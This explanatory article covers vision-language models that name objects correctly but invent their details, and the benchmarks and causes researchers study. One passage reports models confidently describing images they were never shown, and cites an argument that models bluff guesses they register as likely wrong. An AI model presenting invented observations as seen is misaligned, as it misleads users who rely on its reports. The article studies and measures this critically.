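# Why AI models name things correctly and invent their details, and what research on human memory suggests

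## What is partial confabulation?

Partial confabulation is an error in which an AI model names a real thing correctly but gives it details that are false or unsupported by the evidence. It is easiest to spot in vision-language models, which take an image and some text as input and write text in reply. *Mitigating Fine-Grained Hallucination by Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models with Caption Rewrites* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using a picture of two aeroplanes, a small one in flight and a larger one parked on a runway. MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023, described a "small, white, and blue turboprop airplane" on the runway. The picture does show a small aeroplane, but it is in the air, and nobody could make out its colours.

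Wang and colleagues chose this one picture to show off their own training method, ReCaption, so it doesn't indicate how often such errors happen. It is still useful, because the model's description of it contains two different faults. The runway contradicts the picture. The colours are unsupported, since the aeroplane may well be white and blue but the model had no grounds for writing so. Researchers who work on text call a contradiction of the source "intrinsic" and an unsupported addition "extrinsic". Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, illustrate the distinction with a Spanish sentence about a boy jumping over a creek. A translation that turns the boy into a girl contradicts the Spanish, while one that makes the creek "large" adds a detail the Spanish doesn't give. The large creek is like the blue paint, and both count as partial confabulation.

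### Kinds of detail error

Caption errors fall fairly well into five kinds. In the table below, the colours and the runway come from MiniGPT-4's output, and the other entries are made-up examples for the same picture.

| Error | Example | Partial confabulation? | Does a check for objects catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented object | There is a fuel truck | No | Yes |
| Wrong attribute | The small aeroplane is white and blue | Yes | No |
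| Wrong action | The small aeroplane is taxiing | Yes | No |
| Wrong relation | The small aeroplane is on the runway | Yes | No |
| Wrong count | There are three aeroplanes | Yes | No |

The fuel truck falls outside the definition because there is no real object for the false detail to describe. A cat that the model calls a dog also falls outside it, because the model got the name wrong. Some cases are harder to classify. If a caption says a man has an apple when there is no apple, the apple is an invented object, but the caption also gives a false detail about a real man. It seems fair to count both.

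Published taxonomies classify these errors differently. Wang and colleagues treat the runway mistake as an error of behaviour, because the aeroplane is flying and the caption puts it on the ground. *HalLoc* (2025) counts the relative position of two objects as a relation, and the action of a single object ("sleeping woman") as an attribute. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) classifies both actions and quantities as attributes, while *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) places number at the object level. Rates of "attribute errors" from two papers may therefore measure different things. The category closest to partial confabulation appears in *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025). It covers cases where the model is right that an object is present but wrong about its colour, action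 or interaction. One example is a player standing still with a basketball whom the model describes as dunking.

A check for objects alone misses all of this. POPE, a widely used test of this type, consists of yes-or-no questions such as whether there is a car in the image. If MiniGPT-4 were asked whether this picture contains an aeroplane, or a runway, the right answer would be yes both times. The caption names the right objects but connects them wrongly. The larger aeroplane in the picture is on the runway, so the error could be a misbinding, meaning that the model attached a detail from the image to the wrong object. The model may instead have put the other aeroplane on a runway because text so often puts aeroplanes there, and one caption isn't enough to tell which happened.

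### How a vision-language model writes a caption

The usual design has three parts. An image encoder turns patches of the image into a list of vectors, that is, strings of numbers. A connector, often just one or two layers, converts those vectors into the format that a language model uses internally for words. The language model then takes the converted image and the user's request as a single sequence and writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Inference Former*, write each step as

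$$p(o_l \mid o_{<l}, Z) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_o h_l)$$

Here $o_l$ is the token the model is about to write, $o_{<l}$ is everything it has written so far, and $Z$ is the image and the request together. The vector $h_l$ is the language model's internal state at that step, and the matrix $W_o$ converts it into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

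Suppose only three words could follow "a small", with logits of 2 for "white", 1 for "grey" and 0 for "red". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Adding ten to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. "White" can therefore have a high probability without strong evidence in the image. That probability may come from the language prior, which is the probability the model would assign to "white" for an aeroplane from text statistics alone. The model always produces a next token, so it can leave the colour out only if "aeroplane" outscores "white" at that point.

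The model's choice then becomes part of $o_{<l}$ for the next step. After the model writes "small, white, and", another adjective is almost inevitable, even if the image provides little basis for one. The finished sentence doesn't show which words came from the image and which came from the preceding words.

MiniGPT-4 (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is about as simple as this design gets. The researchers froze an existing image encoder and an existing language model, Vicuna, and trained a single layer between them on roughly five million captioned images. The resulting model tended to repeat itself and write fragments, so they fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. These were long image descriptions that the first-stage model had drafted itself, in response to a prompt asking for "as many details as possible". If a draft was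 80 tokens or shorter, a second prompt told the model to continue. ChatGPT then repaired repetitions and broken sentences, and the researchers checked each description by hand and kept about 3,500 of 5,000. Because ChatGPT saw only the text, only the manual check could have caught a wrong colour. The fine-tuning examples all rewarded long, detailed answers.

The encoder-and-connector design isn't limited to small open models. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) attributes it to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, among others, all since replaced by newer models. But *NeoMME* (2026) lists several models, such as Fuyu and EVE, that drop the separate encoder and feed image patches straight into the language model. These models still write one token at a time.

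### The same error without a picture

A model can also do this without an image. Suppose it credits Emily Brontë with *Jane Eyre*. The novelist and the novel are both real, but her sister Charlotte wrote it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives a narrower example about the cancer drug sotorasib. Asked what the drug targets, a language model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which has the right protein but the wrong final letter. By contrast, when Berberette and colleagues asked the model LLaMA-2 7B for a source for its description of detritivores (animals that eat dead matter), it cited and summarised a paper that does not exist. Like the fuel truck, the paper was entirely invented.

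Text-only errors are harder to check against the evidence than errors about images. A reader can look at an image to see whether it supports "white and blue", but the evidence for a text-only answer is what training left in the model's parameters, which nobody can read directly. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, accept that no outside test can verify whether a model truly possesses a piece of knowledge. As a proxy, they count the knowledge as accessible if some rewording of the question, or some other setting of the model, produces the right answer.

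### Why "confabulation"

Most of the AI literature calls all these errors hallucinations. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, and that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for a false account that a patient gives without recognising it as false. They describe it as a mistaken reconstruction shaped by existing knowledge, expectation and context. The US standards agency NIST also adopted the word in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), noting complaints that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software.

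The case for "confabulation" is a little weaker for models that take images. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) agree that the term suits text models, but think "hallucination" fits speech-recognition systems better, since those turn a signal from the world into words. By that reasoning, either term could fit a model that describes images. "Confabulation" seems to fit the aeroplane case better, because the model got the aeroplane right and supplied the rest, which looks more like filling a gap than like seeing something that isn't there.

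The clinical word "confabulation" also implies that the speaker does not mean to deceive. This seems harmless to apply to models, but it leaves open whether a model believes what it writes. A model might produce a falsehood without intent because it holds a mistaken belief, or because it has no beliefs to express. De Boer and colleagues point out that patients who confabulate typically do believe their false memories, and that patients and models behave alike but through quite different mechanisms. *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, a news report on a debate over the term in medicine, quotes a critic named Brender who thinks "confabulation" has unwanted implications too, because any talk of intention implies goals and aims. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* rejects the idea that the model is making an innocent mistake. It argues that training rewards right guesses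 and doesn't punish wrong ones, so models guess even while registering that the guess is probably wrong. If that is right, a student bluffing through an exam is a much better comparison than a sincere patient.

Technical papers define "confabulation" in two nearly opposite ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines it as a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant factors such as the random seed. Kim and colleagues use the word only for wrong answers that persist through every rewording and setting they try, provided the model never expresses doubt. A model that answers G12D on one run and G12C on the next is confabulating by the first definition. By the second, its error is a "semantic illusion", because the model could have given the right answer. The term "partial confabulation" does not depend on either definition.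 It describes only the output, a right name with an ungrounded detail, and the cause and stability of the error remain to be investigated.

### Accuracy and honesty

Honesty here means presenting as seen or known only what the model has evidence for, and marking the rest as uncertain or leaving it out. By this standard, MiniGPT-4's description of the small aeroplane as white and blue would be no more honest if those colours turned out to be right. The standard is stricter than everyday sincerity, which a confabulating patient has. It applies whether or not the model has beliefs, because it depends on whether the evidence supports the statement. An honest description can also be inaccurate, as "It may be grey, though it is too far away to tell" would be if the aeroplane were white.

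Scoring often fails to separate confident errors from expressed uncertainty. A score that counts only right and wrong answers gives a model no credit for admitting doubt. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 first authors on papers about hallucination in text models. All but one thought researchers should make this distinction, but only four had made it in their own work.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gives the starkest evidence that a model can be accurate without being honest. The researchers asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other leading models of late 2025 questions about images, but left out the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time. On six standard benchmarks, four such models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy without the images. Many of their answers were correct even though they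 had invented the observations behind them. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and that it should guess, its accuracy fell.

These are not partial confabulations, since with no image there is nothing real to name. Asadi and colleagues distinguish them from made-up details about an image that is there. Without an image, no visual detail can be grounded, so stating one confidently is a failure of honesty even if it happens to be correct. Answers are harder to judge when the model does have the image. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) labels an answer "mirage-like" when the model gives the same answer, in much the same words, with and without the image. That is a reasonable warning sign, but a model could correctly use an image of a yellow banana and still write what it would have written without it.

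## How are invented details measured?

### Yes-or-no questions

Researchers began by counting invented objects. In 2018, Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, which measures the share of objects mentioned in a caption that are absent from the image. It uses human captions and object outlines to determine what the image contains. Because CHAIR checks only objects, it would not count MiniGPT-4's small aeroplane on the runway as an error. CHAIR scores are also unstable, which Pham and Schott (2024), in *H-POPE*, attribute to their dependence on the wording of the request and the length of the caption.

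Yifan Li and colleagues published POPE, the yes-or-no test for objects, in 2023. Its most common version, as described in *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), uses 500 photographs from COCO, a dataset in which annotators recorded every object of 80 kinds. Each photograph comes with six questions, three about objects that are there and three about objects that aren't. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear alongside what is in the picture. Li and colleagues called this last set adversarial, because a model could guess from a fork and a bowl that there is probably a knife.

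Wang and colleagues extended the format to details in a test called FGHE (Fine-Grained Object Hallucination Evaluation). Annotators wrote 200 questions about 50 COCO images, half with yes as the right answer and half with no. Of these, 98 concern relations between several objects, 87 concern attributes ("Is the man's clothing blue in the picture?") and only 15 concern behaviour. The test is very small, which matters because Wang and colleagues later used it to judge their own training method. For a model that gets 70 per cent right, the margin of error is about six points either way on the whole set and about ten on the attribute questions. Each behaviour question is worth nearly seven points of the behaviour score.

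### Separating sensitivity from a habit of saying yes

A model can do well on half of these questions simply by agreeing. Wang and colleagues found that two of the four models they tested, LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT, answered yes to most questions. On a balanced test, a model that always says yes gets 50 per cent accuracy, which looks as bad as it is. But POPE's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of yes answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that the model accepts). Always saying yes gives a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, so

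$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} = 66.7\%$$

A model that tossed a coin would get 50 per cent.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, offers a better pair of measures. Let $H$ be the hit rate, the share of present details that the model accepts, and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the share of absent details that it accepts. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

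The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.9)$ is about 1.28. The formulas assume that each question produces some amount of evidence for the detail, and that the answer is yes when the evidence passes a threshold. The amount varies between questions but is higher on average when the detail is present than when it is absent. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between these two averages. Response bias, $c$, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them, so a negative value means a bias towards yes. The formulas also assume that the evidence follows normal curves of equal width in both cases, which may not hold for a given AI model.

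Suppose a model accepts 90 per cent of the details that are present and 70 per cent of those that are absent. Its sensitivity is weak, with a $d'$ of 1.28 − 0.52, or about 0.76, and it has a strong yes bias, with a $c$ of about −0.90. Its accuracy is 60 per cent and its F1 is 69 per cent. An unbiased model with the same sensitivity would score 65 per cent on both. F1 therefore ranks the biased model higher, although the two models distinguish present details from absent ones equally well.

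F1 and $d'$ can also rank real models differently. The counts that Neuhaus and Hein published for 17 open models are enough to calculate $d'$ and $c$. On the original POPE labels, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO has 96 per cent hits and 21 per cent false alarms, for a $d'$ of 2.56 and a $c$ of −0.46. PaliGemma2-3B answers yes much less often, with 80 per cent hits and 3 per cent false alarms, for a $d'$ of 2.76 and a $c$ of +0.55. The InternVL model scores slightly higher on F1, at 88.8 to 87.4, but slightly lower on $d'$.

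Bias can also change direction between objects and their details. Pham and Schott tested three models of about 7B parameters on a two-step version of POPE, which asks whether an object is present and then asks about its colour, material or shape. With randomly chosen false details, LLaVA scored 81 per cent on objects and 67 per cent on attributes, and InstructBLIP scored 86 and 72. The third model, mPLUG-Owl, seemed to reverse the pattern, scoring 54 and 57, which surprised them.

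mPLUG-Owl's higher accuracy on attributes than on objects is less surprising given its bias towards answering yes about objects. It said yes to 93 per cent of the object questions and 45 per cent of the attribute questions. If yes was the right answer to half the questions of each kind, its $d'$ was roughly 0.5 for objects and 0.37 for attributes. Objects also have the higher $d'$ in two of the three other ways Pham and Schott chose false details, one of which takes them from elsewhere in the picture to test for misbinding. So in most of these settings mPLUG-Owl was probably no better at attributes than at objects. It said yes less often to attribute questions, which raised its accuracy on a balanced test.

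### One false detail among true ones

A short question about a single colour does not closely resemble partial confabulation, in which a false detail appears in an otherwise correct description. *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead places the falsehood in a question that is otherwise accurate. Its pilot study tested InternVL3.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on seven queries per image. The first query mentioned a single object, and later ones added attributes and relations. Each query contained exactly one falsehood, so the right answer was always no.

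On one set of images, the model's accuracy fell from about 80 per cent on the simplest queries to about 20 per cent on the most detailed. On a second, larger set, it fell from about 58 per cent to about 15. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so the model was accepting most of the false descriptions by the end. Because every query in the pilot was false, its results can't show how much of the fall came from lost sensitivity and how much from a growing tendency to say yes to long queries that are mostly right. A multiple-choice rerun that included true queries showed the same decline, and the model accepted false queries far more often than it rejected true ones. A growing bias towards saying yes probably explains a good part of the decline.

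The main benchmark is designed to remove that bias. It starts from a scene graph, a structured record of the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. FINER-CompreCap uses graphs that human annotators had already made for 560 COCO images. For FINER-DOCCI, Xiao and colleagues used Gemini-2.0-Flash to extract the graphs from long human-written captions of 5,000 images. A language model then wrote four false alternatives for every item in a graph, such as "pillar" for "door frame".

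Some of these alternatives turned out to be true. In one picture, the supposedly false alternative for "wall" was "ground", which was in plain view. To catch such cases, the researchers gave a large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the true item and its four alternatives and had it pick the one that matched the image. They replaced any alternative it confidently picked.

Each question then comes in two versions. If the image shows a cat and a door frame, the model must say whether it can see a cat and a door frame in the true version, and a cat and a pillar in the false version. It chooses from five options, one beginning "Yes" and four beginning "No, but I can see", each followed by a different description of the scene. The model scores only if it gets both versions right, so always answering yes scores zero. Choosing at random from the five options succeeds 4 per cent of the time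 (one in five, twice). Tossing a coin between yes and no, then picking at random from the four no options if necessary, succeeds 6.25 per cent of the time.

A further set of "what" questions hides the falsehood in the premise. The image might show a dog with brown fur under a table, and the question is what the dog with yellow fur is standing under. "Table" is one of the options, but the right answer is the one that corrects the colour. These are the percentages of pairs that each model, and a small group of people, got right on FINER-DOCCI:

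| | Several objects | Several attributes | Several relations | "What" questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 10.1 | 12.3 | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 48.7 | 47.5 | 36.7 | 23.4 |
| InternVL-3.5 (8B) | 58.1 | 54.3 | 41.8 | 16.8 |
| InternVL-3.5 (14B) | 58.6 | 55.9 | 41.4 | 15.6 |
| InternVL-3.5 (38B) | 62.3 | 64.8 | 54.2 | 36.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64.4 | 64.5 | 56.7 | 49.6 |
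| People | 92.5 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Paired scores look lower than ordinary accuracy. If a model's errors on the two versions were independent, Gemini-2.5-Flash's 49.6 per cent would correspond to about 70 per cent on each question. The gap to human performance is still large. The "what" questions were the hardest for every model except LLaVA-1.6, which did badly on everything. They are a slightly odd test of perception, because a model that has identified the scene correctly can still fail by answering "table". In ordinary conversation, that might even be the helpful reply, but here the answer options included the correction, and most people chose it.

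Scores also fell as questions listed more items, though much less for objects than for attributes and relations. Part of the difficulty comes from the sentence, not the image. When Xiao and colleagues moved the false object from first to last in a list of three, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score dropped by about 15 points.

### Checking a free description claim by claim

All these tests supply the false detail and record whether the model accepts it. Captions are harder to score because the model produces the details itself, and nobody knows in advance what it will write. Researchers usually break the caption into small claims and check each one.

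Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, call their version decomposed natural language inference, or DNLI. A language model, Gemini, splits the caption into single claims, compares each one with a detailed reference description of the image, and labels the claim entailed (the reference supports it), contradicted (the reference rules it out) or neutral (the reference does neither).

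Suppose the reference for the aeroplane picture were "A small aeroplane flies under a cloudy sky, and a larger one is parked on a runway." That contains about six claims: a small aeroplane, its flight, the clouds, a larger aeroplane, that it is parked, and the runway it is parked on. Suppose also that a model wrote "A small white and blue aeroplane is on the runway under a cloudy sky." Its five claims would come out like this:

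| Claim in the caption | Label |
| --- | --- |
| There is a small aeroplane | Entailed |
| It is white | Neutral |
| It is blue | Neutral |
| It is on the runway | Contradicted |
| The sky is cloudy | Entailed |

Precision is the number of entailed claims divided by the number of claims in the caption, here 2/5 or 40 per cent. Recall is the number of entailed claims divided by the number in the reference, here 2/6 or 33 per cent. The same divisions for contradicted claims give 1/5 and 1/6. (The formulas printed in the paper swap these last two, but its published scores fit the version here.)

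DNLI counts neutral claims as neither correct nor wrong. Yanuka and colleagues explain that a neutral claim may be a matter of taste, such as "vibrant atmosphere", or a visual fact that the reference writer left out. If the aeroplane really were white and close enough to see, "it is white" would still be neutral against this reference. But an invented colour gets the same label, so DNLI catches contradictions much better than unsupported additions. It would not count the white and blue paint, one of the two faults in MiniGPT-4's description, as an error.

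Annotators who look at the image can settle many neutral cases. Yanuka and colleagues had three people judge each claim for a sample of 20 images per model and took the majority view. The human labels correlated fairly well with the automatic ones (0.73 for human-written references and 0.67 for machine-written ones, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the overall rates could still differ widely. For one version of PaliGemma, the automatic method labelled 39 per cent of claims as contradicted, while the annotators labelled 19 per cent that way. For TinyLLaVA, trained on the same captions, the automatic figure was 38 per cent and the human figure was 52 per cent. Some of the difference may come from the small human sample, but these gaps are a good reason not to read an automatic score as the share of a model's claims that are false.

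Other methods replace the reference paragraph with a structured list. *PLANE* (2026) includes a test called GIFT, for which annotators recorded 2,120 objects, attributes and relations in 206 images. A parser extracts the same kinds of item from a model's caption, and a trained judge compares the two lists. GIFT reports both a hallucination rate and a coverage rate, for much the same reason that DNLI reports precision and recall.

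A model can nearly always raise its precision, the share of its claims that are correct, by saying less. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts two descriptions of the same bird. Gemini-3-Flash called it a "vibrant bluebird", while Gemini-3-Pro identified it as a male Eastern Bluebird and gave it a "rusty-orange chest". The more detailed description carries more risk of error, so a measure that counted only errors would always favour the vaguer one, and would favour "a bird" even more. Some errors don't come from attempting more detail, though. For another image in the same paper, most models, including Gemini-3-Pro, described a mesh fence as behind some bears when it was in front of them.

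### Marking the false words

Readers can't tell which words to distrust from an error rate for the whole caption. In *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues collected 6,854 descriptions that twelve models wrote of 4,759 images, and had 211 annotators mark the false words. The annotators sorted the errors into six types: object, attribute, number, relation, written text and named fact (for instance, the wrong country). In GPT-4o's descriptions, attributes made up 35 per cent of the errors and objects 30, so a test limited to objects would have missed about 70 per cent of them.

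Wada and colleagues then trained a system, also called ZINA, to do the marking automatically. One model lists the false phrases, ordinary software puts tags around them, and a second model reviews each tag. ZINA's F1 score for finding the right words and naming the right type of error was 45.2 per cent, compared with 29.4 per cent for GPT-4o. Wada and colleagues say it still often misses errors.

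Both systems also had a human-written reference caption, which makes the task much easier than checking a description against a picture. When the researchers removed the image but kept the reference, GPT-4o's score fell only to 27.0, so most of its score came from comparing two texts.

For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-3-Pro describe 1,000 images in captions that averaged about 200 words. Annotators then corrected the factual errors and changed as little else as possible, so comparing the two versions shows which words were wrong. At least one error appeared in 90 per cent of the captions for film posters, 88 per cent for film frames, 68 per cent for software screens, 41 per cent for charts and 26 per cent for nature photographs. The 200 nature captions had 69 errors in total, and the film-frame captions had 613. A leading model of late 2025 made these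 errors unprompted, which yes-or-no tests can't reveal. The errors include misread text and other mistakes besides partial confabulation. Everyday rates are probably lower, because the prompts asked for detailed visual facts and the researchers chose images likely to cause errors.

Other models then received the image and the caption and had to copy out the caption with tags around the false words. The best, Qwen3.5-397B, reached an F1 of only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0.07. Errors in spatial relations were among the hardest to find, and misread text was comparatively easy.

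The researchers also made an artificial version by planting errors in the corrected captions. They discarded any errors that a language model spotted without seeing the image, so the remaining ones should require looking at the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.66 on this version and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45. These scores are evidently a poor predictor of how well a model will find real errors, although they rank the models in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.86).

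Copying may be part of the difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.09 even on the planted errors, which seems too low for poor vision alone to explain. Wada and colleagues found that a single model that had to copy and tag at once scored 21.9 per cent, less than half of ZINA's score with the same amount of training. So a model with a low score on *DetailVerifyBench* might still recognise an error it had missed if someone pointed to it and asked.

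### When the labels are wrong

All these scores depend on labels, and even object labels can be unreliable. Neuhaus and Hein had two people recheck all of POPE's answers. Of the questions marked yes, 9.3 per cent were marked incorrectly and another 13.8 per cent were ambiguous. COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, and a kite over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. Errors were rarer among the questions marked no, at 1.7 per cent, and mostly involved things easy to overlook, such as a person behind glass.

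Correcting the labels moved InternVL2.5-26B from first place to tenth by average F1, and Ovis2-4B from third to first. On the random questions, the number of false alarms, where a model says yes to an object that isn't there, nearly doubled for most models. The original labels had hidden the extra false alarms because COCO's annotators had often made the same mistake.

Label errors also affect signal-detection measures. With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO's $d'$ rises from 2.56 to about 3.7 and PaliGemma2-3B's from 2.76 to about 3.2, which reverses their order. But the InternVL model now misses only about three of some 1,180 present objects, and $d'$ is very sensitive to small changes when the hit rate is close to 100%. Seven more misses would make the two models' scores equal.

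Label errors matter most when models are already good, because they then make up a large share of the measured mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single look at the image and sends others on for closer inspection. Under POPE's original labels, 234 of its single-look answers counted as wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right and 41 were dropped as ambiguous, so problems with the test accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent errors, and 56 remained.

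The answer key is probably less reliable for details than for objects, since people disagree more about a colour or a pose than about whether there is a car. One person in the FINER study lost a point by choosing "bald ears that flap sideways" for a dog over "floppy ears that hang down". Xiao and colleagues checked only part of their data by hand and accept that some errors remain. Paired scoring magnifies these errors. If 5 per cent of the answers in the key were wrong at random, a perfect model would score about 90 per cent. That would matter for a model scoring 85 per cent, but it can't explain Gemini-2.5-Flash's 49.6 per cent, because people reached 90 per cent on the same kind of question. However, each person answered only 20 questions per category.

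### The strongest models

Fine-grained scores for the leading models of late 2026 are scarce. *FREAK* (March 2026) uses generated and edited pictures that defy common sense in a single detail, and reports that the best models of the time still did worse than people. Its test set is small, and the editing may have left traces in the pictures. *From Seeing to Reporting* (October 2026) covers GPT-6.1, Gemini 3.8 and Sonnet 5.5, but it tests how reliably they report whole sets of objects, such as the goods on a packed shop shelf, not whether they describe each object correctly. The most direct evidence on a leading model's own captions is still the count of Gemini-3-Pro's errors in *DetailVerifyBench*. Gemini 3.8 had overtaken that model by October, so those error rates may well be out of date.

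## Why does a model that recognises an object get its details wrong?

A model might call a yellow hydrant red because most hydrants are red, because the picture is too dark to show the colour, or because there is a red car next to it. It might also have kept writing after describing everything it could see clearly. More than one of these causes can contribute to the same error. Most of the experiments use open models with 3B to 13B parameters. Several test only whether a model can tell if an object is present, so their results may not fully apply to details.

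### Expectation

Bayes' rule shows how an expectation should combine with what is in the picture. For a known object $o$, a possible attribute $a$ and visual evidence $e$,

$$P(a \mid o, e) = \frac{P(e \mid a, o)\,P(a \mid o)}{\sum_{a'} P(e \mid a', o)\,P(a' \mid o)}$$

The prior, $P(a \mid o)$, is how common the attribute is among such objects. The other term, $P(e \mid a, o)$, is the probability that the picture would look as it does if the object had that attribute. The denominator adds up the product of these two terms for every possible attribute, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

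Suppose 70 per cent of hydrants are red, 20 per cent are yellow and 10 per cent are some other colour (these figures are invented). A dim picture favours yellow over every other colour by 2 to 1. The products are then 0.7 × 1 for red, 0.2 × 2 for yellow and 0.1 × 1 for the rest, which add up to 1.2. Red gets 0.7/1.2, or 58 per cent. A clearer picture that favours yellow by 10 to 1 reverses the order:

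| | Before looking | Evidence 2 to 1 for yellow | Evidence 10 to 1 for yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 70% | 58% | 25% |
| Yellow | 20% | 33% | 71% |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 4% |

The best guess changes from red to yellow when the evidence reaches 3.5 to 1, which is the ratio of the two priors.

In the dim picture, "red" is the best guess even though the evidence points to yellow. A model that answered "red" would be right for 58 per cent of the hydrants that look like this one. So an error due to expectation needn't be a malfunction, although it is a failure of honesty if the caption just says "a red hydrant", the same words the model would use if it were 99 per cent sure. A model might also give its expectations more weight than Bayes' rule allows. One way to check is to give it clear evidence against them.

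In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured pictures of everyday objects, making a strawberry blue, for example. When asked what colour "this" strawberry was, three open 7B models gave the visible colour 82 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 82 to 87 per cent for pictures with the normal colours. Most mistakes confused similar shades, such as gold and orange. The models relied on the picture even when the question was what colour most strawberries are, and a recoloured picture cut their accuracy on that question to between 38 and 47 per cent.

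Each picture showed a single object on a plain background, so the visual evidence was about as strong as it could be. The results rule out the idea that expectation always overrides what is in the image, but they are little help in predicting what a model does when the evidence is weaker, as in a photo of a hydrant at dusk.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, used recoloured pictures from the same collection to find where the stored colour enters the computation. They asked five open models two questions about each picture, such as what colour this strawberry is and what colour strawberries usually are. They then copied the output of single components from one run into the other and checked whether the answer changed. Most of the effect came from 2.5 to 4.8 per cent of the attention heads, the components that carry information from one position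 in the sequence to another. Switching these heads off changed 68 to 96 per cent of the answers about usual colours to the visible colour, but changed at most 7.5 per cent of the answers about the visible colour.

These models answer with the visible colour by default and need extra processing to give the usual colour. But Lietzow and colleagues kept only the pictures for which a model got both questions right, so their experiments explain how a model retrieves the usual colour on request. The same heads may also insert the usual colour into captions when the prompt doesn't ask for it, but that would need a separate test.

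### Is the encoder or the language model at fault?

The best-known evidence that expectation causes errors comes from questions about whether objects are present. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) took the questions from POPE's random set that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and tested the model's image encoder alone on them. The encoder, CLIP, comes with a matching text encoder, so it can score how well an image fits a phrase such as "A photo of a dog". It got 83 per cent of these questions right. Ren and colleagues concluded that the encoder can detect the objects and that the language model mainly causes the errors.

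The 83 per cent is much less impressive than it looks. The published precision and recall imply that in about 82 per cent of these failures, the object was present and LLaVA answered no, so always answering yes would have scored about 82 per cent. The remaining failures, in which LLaVA answered yes about an absent object, are the ones that matter for confabulation, and the encoder got only about 15 per cent of them right.

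The encoder also does worse overall than the full model. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), CLIP alone scores 83.33 per cent on POPE's random setting, while LLaVA, which uses CLIP as its encoder, scores 91.33 per cent. The rest of the model seems to correct more errors from the encoder than it introduces.

Ren and colleagues also compared LLaVA's output probabilities with and without the image. The two sets differed less when the answer was wrong, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of 0.46, compared with 1.20 when it was right. This result is expected if the language prior dominates when the model errs, but also if the image is unclear, because Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged when the evidence favours no answer over another.

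The simpler version of their remedy replaces the usual logits with

$$2\,l_m - l_u$$

where $l_m$ are the logits with the image and $l_u$ the logits without it. If the model follows Bayes' rule, $l_u$ is the log of the prior and $l_m$ is the log of the prior plus the log of the evidence. The formula then keeps the prior as it was and counts the evidence twice. For the dim hydrant, 2 to 1 becomes 4 to 1, which puts yellow at 50 per cent and red at 44. NoLan raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE by up to 6.45 points, so giving the image more weight does seem to help with objects. With hydrants it would help on the yellow ones, at the cost of more errors on red ones that happen to look yellowish.

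One of Ren and colleagues' examples does concern a detail. They showed LLaVA-1.5-13B a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, and it gave the number of dwarfs as seven, the same answer it gave without the picture. This is hard to explain unless expectation played a role, though it is a single case.

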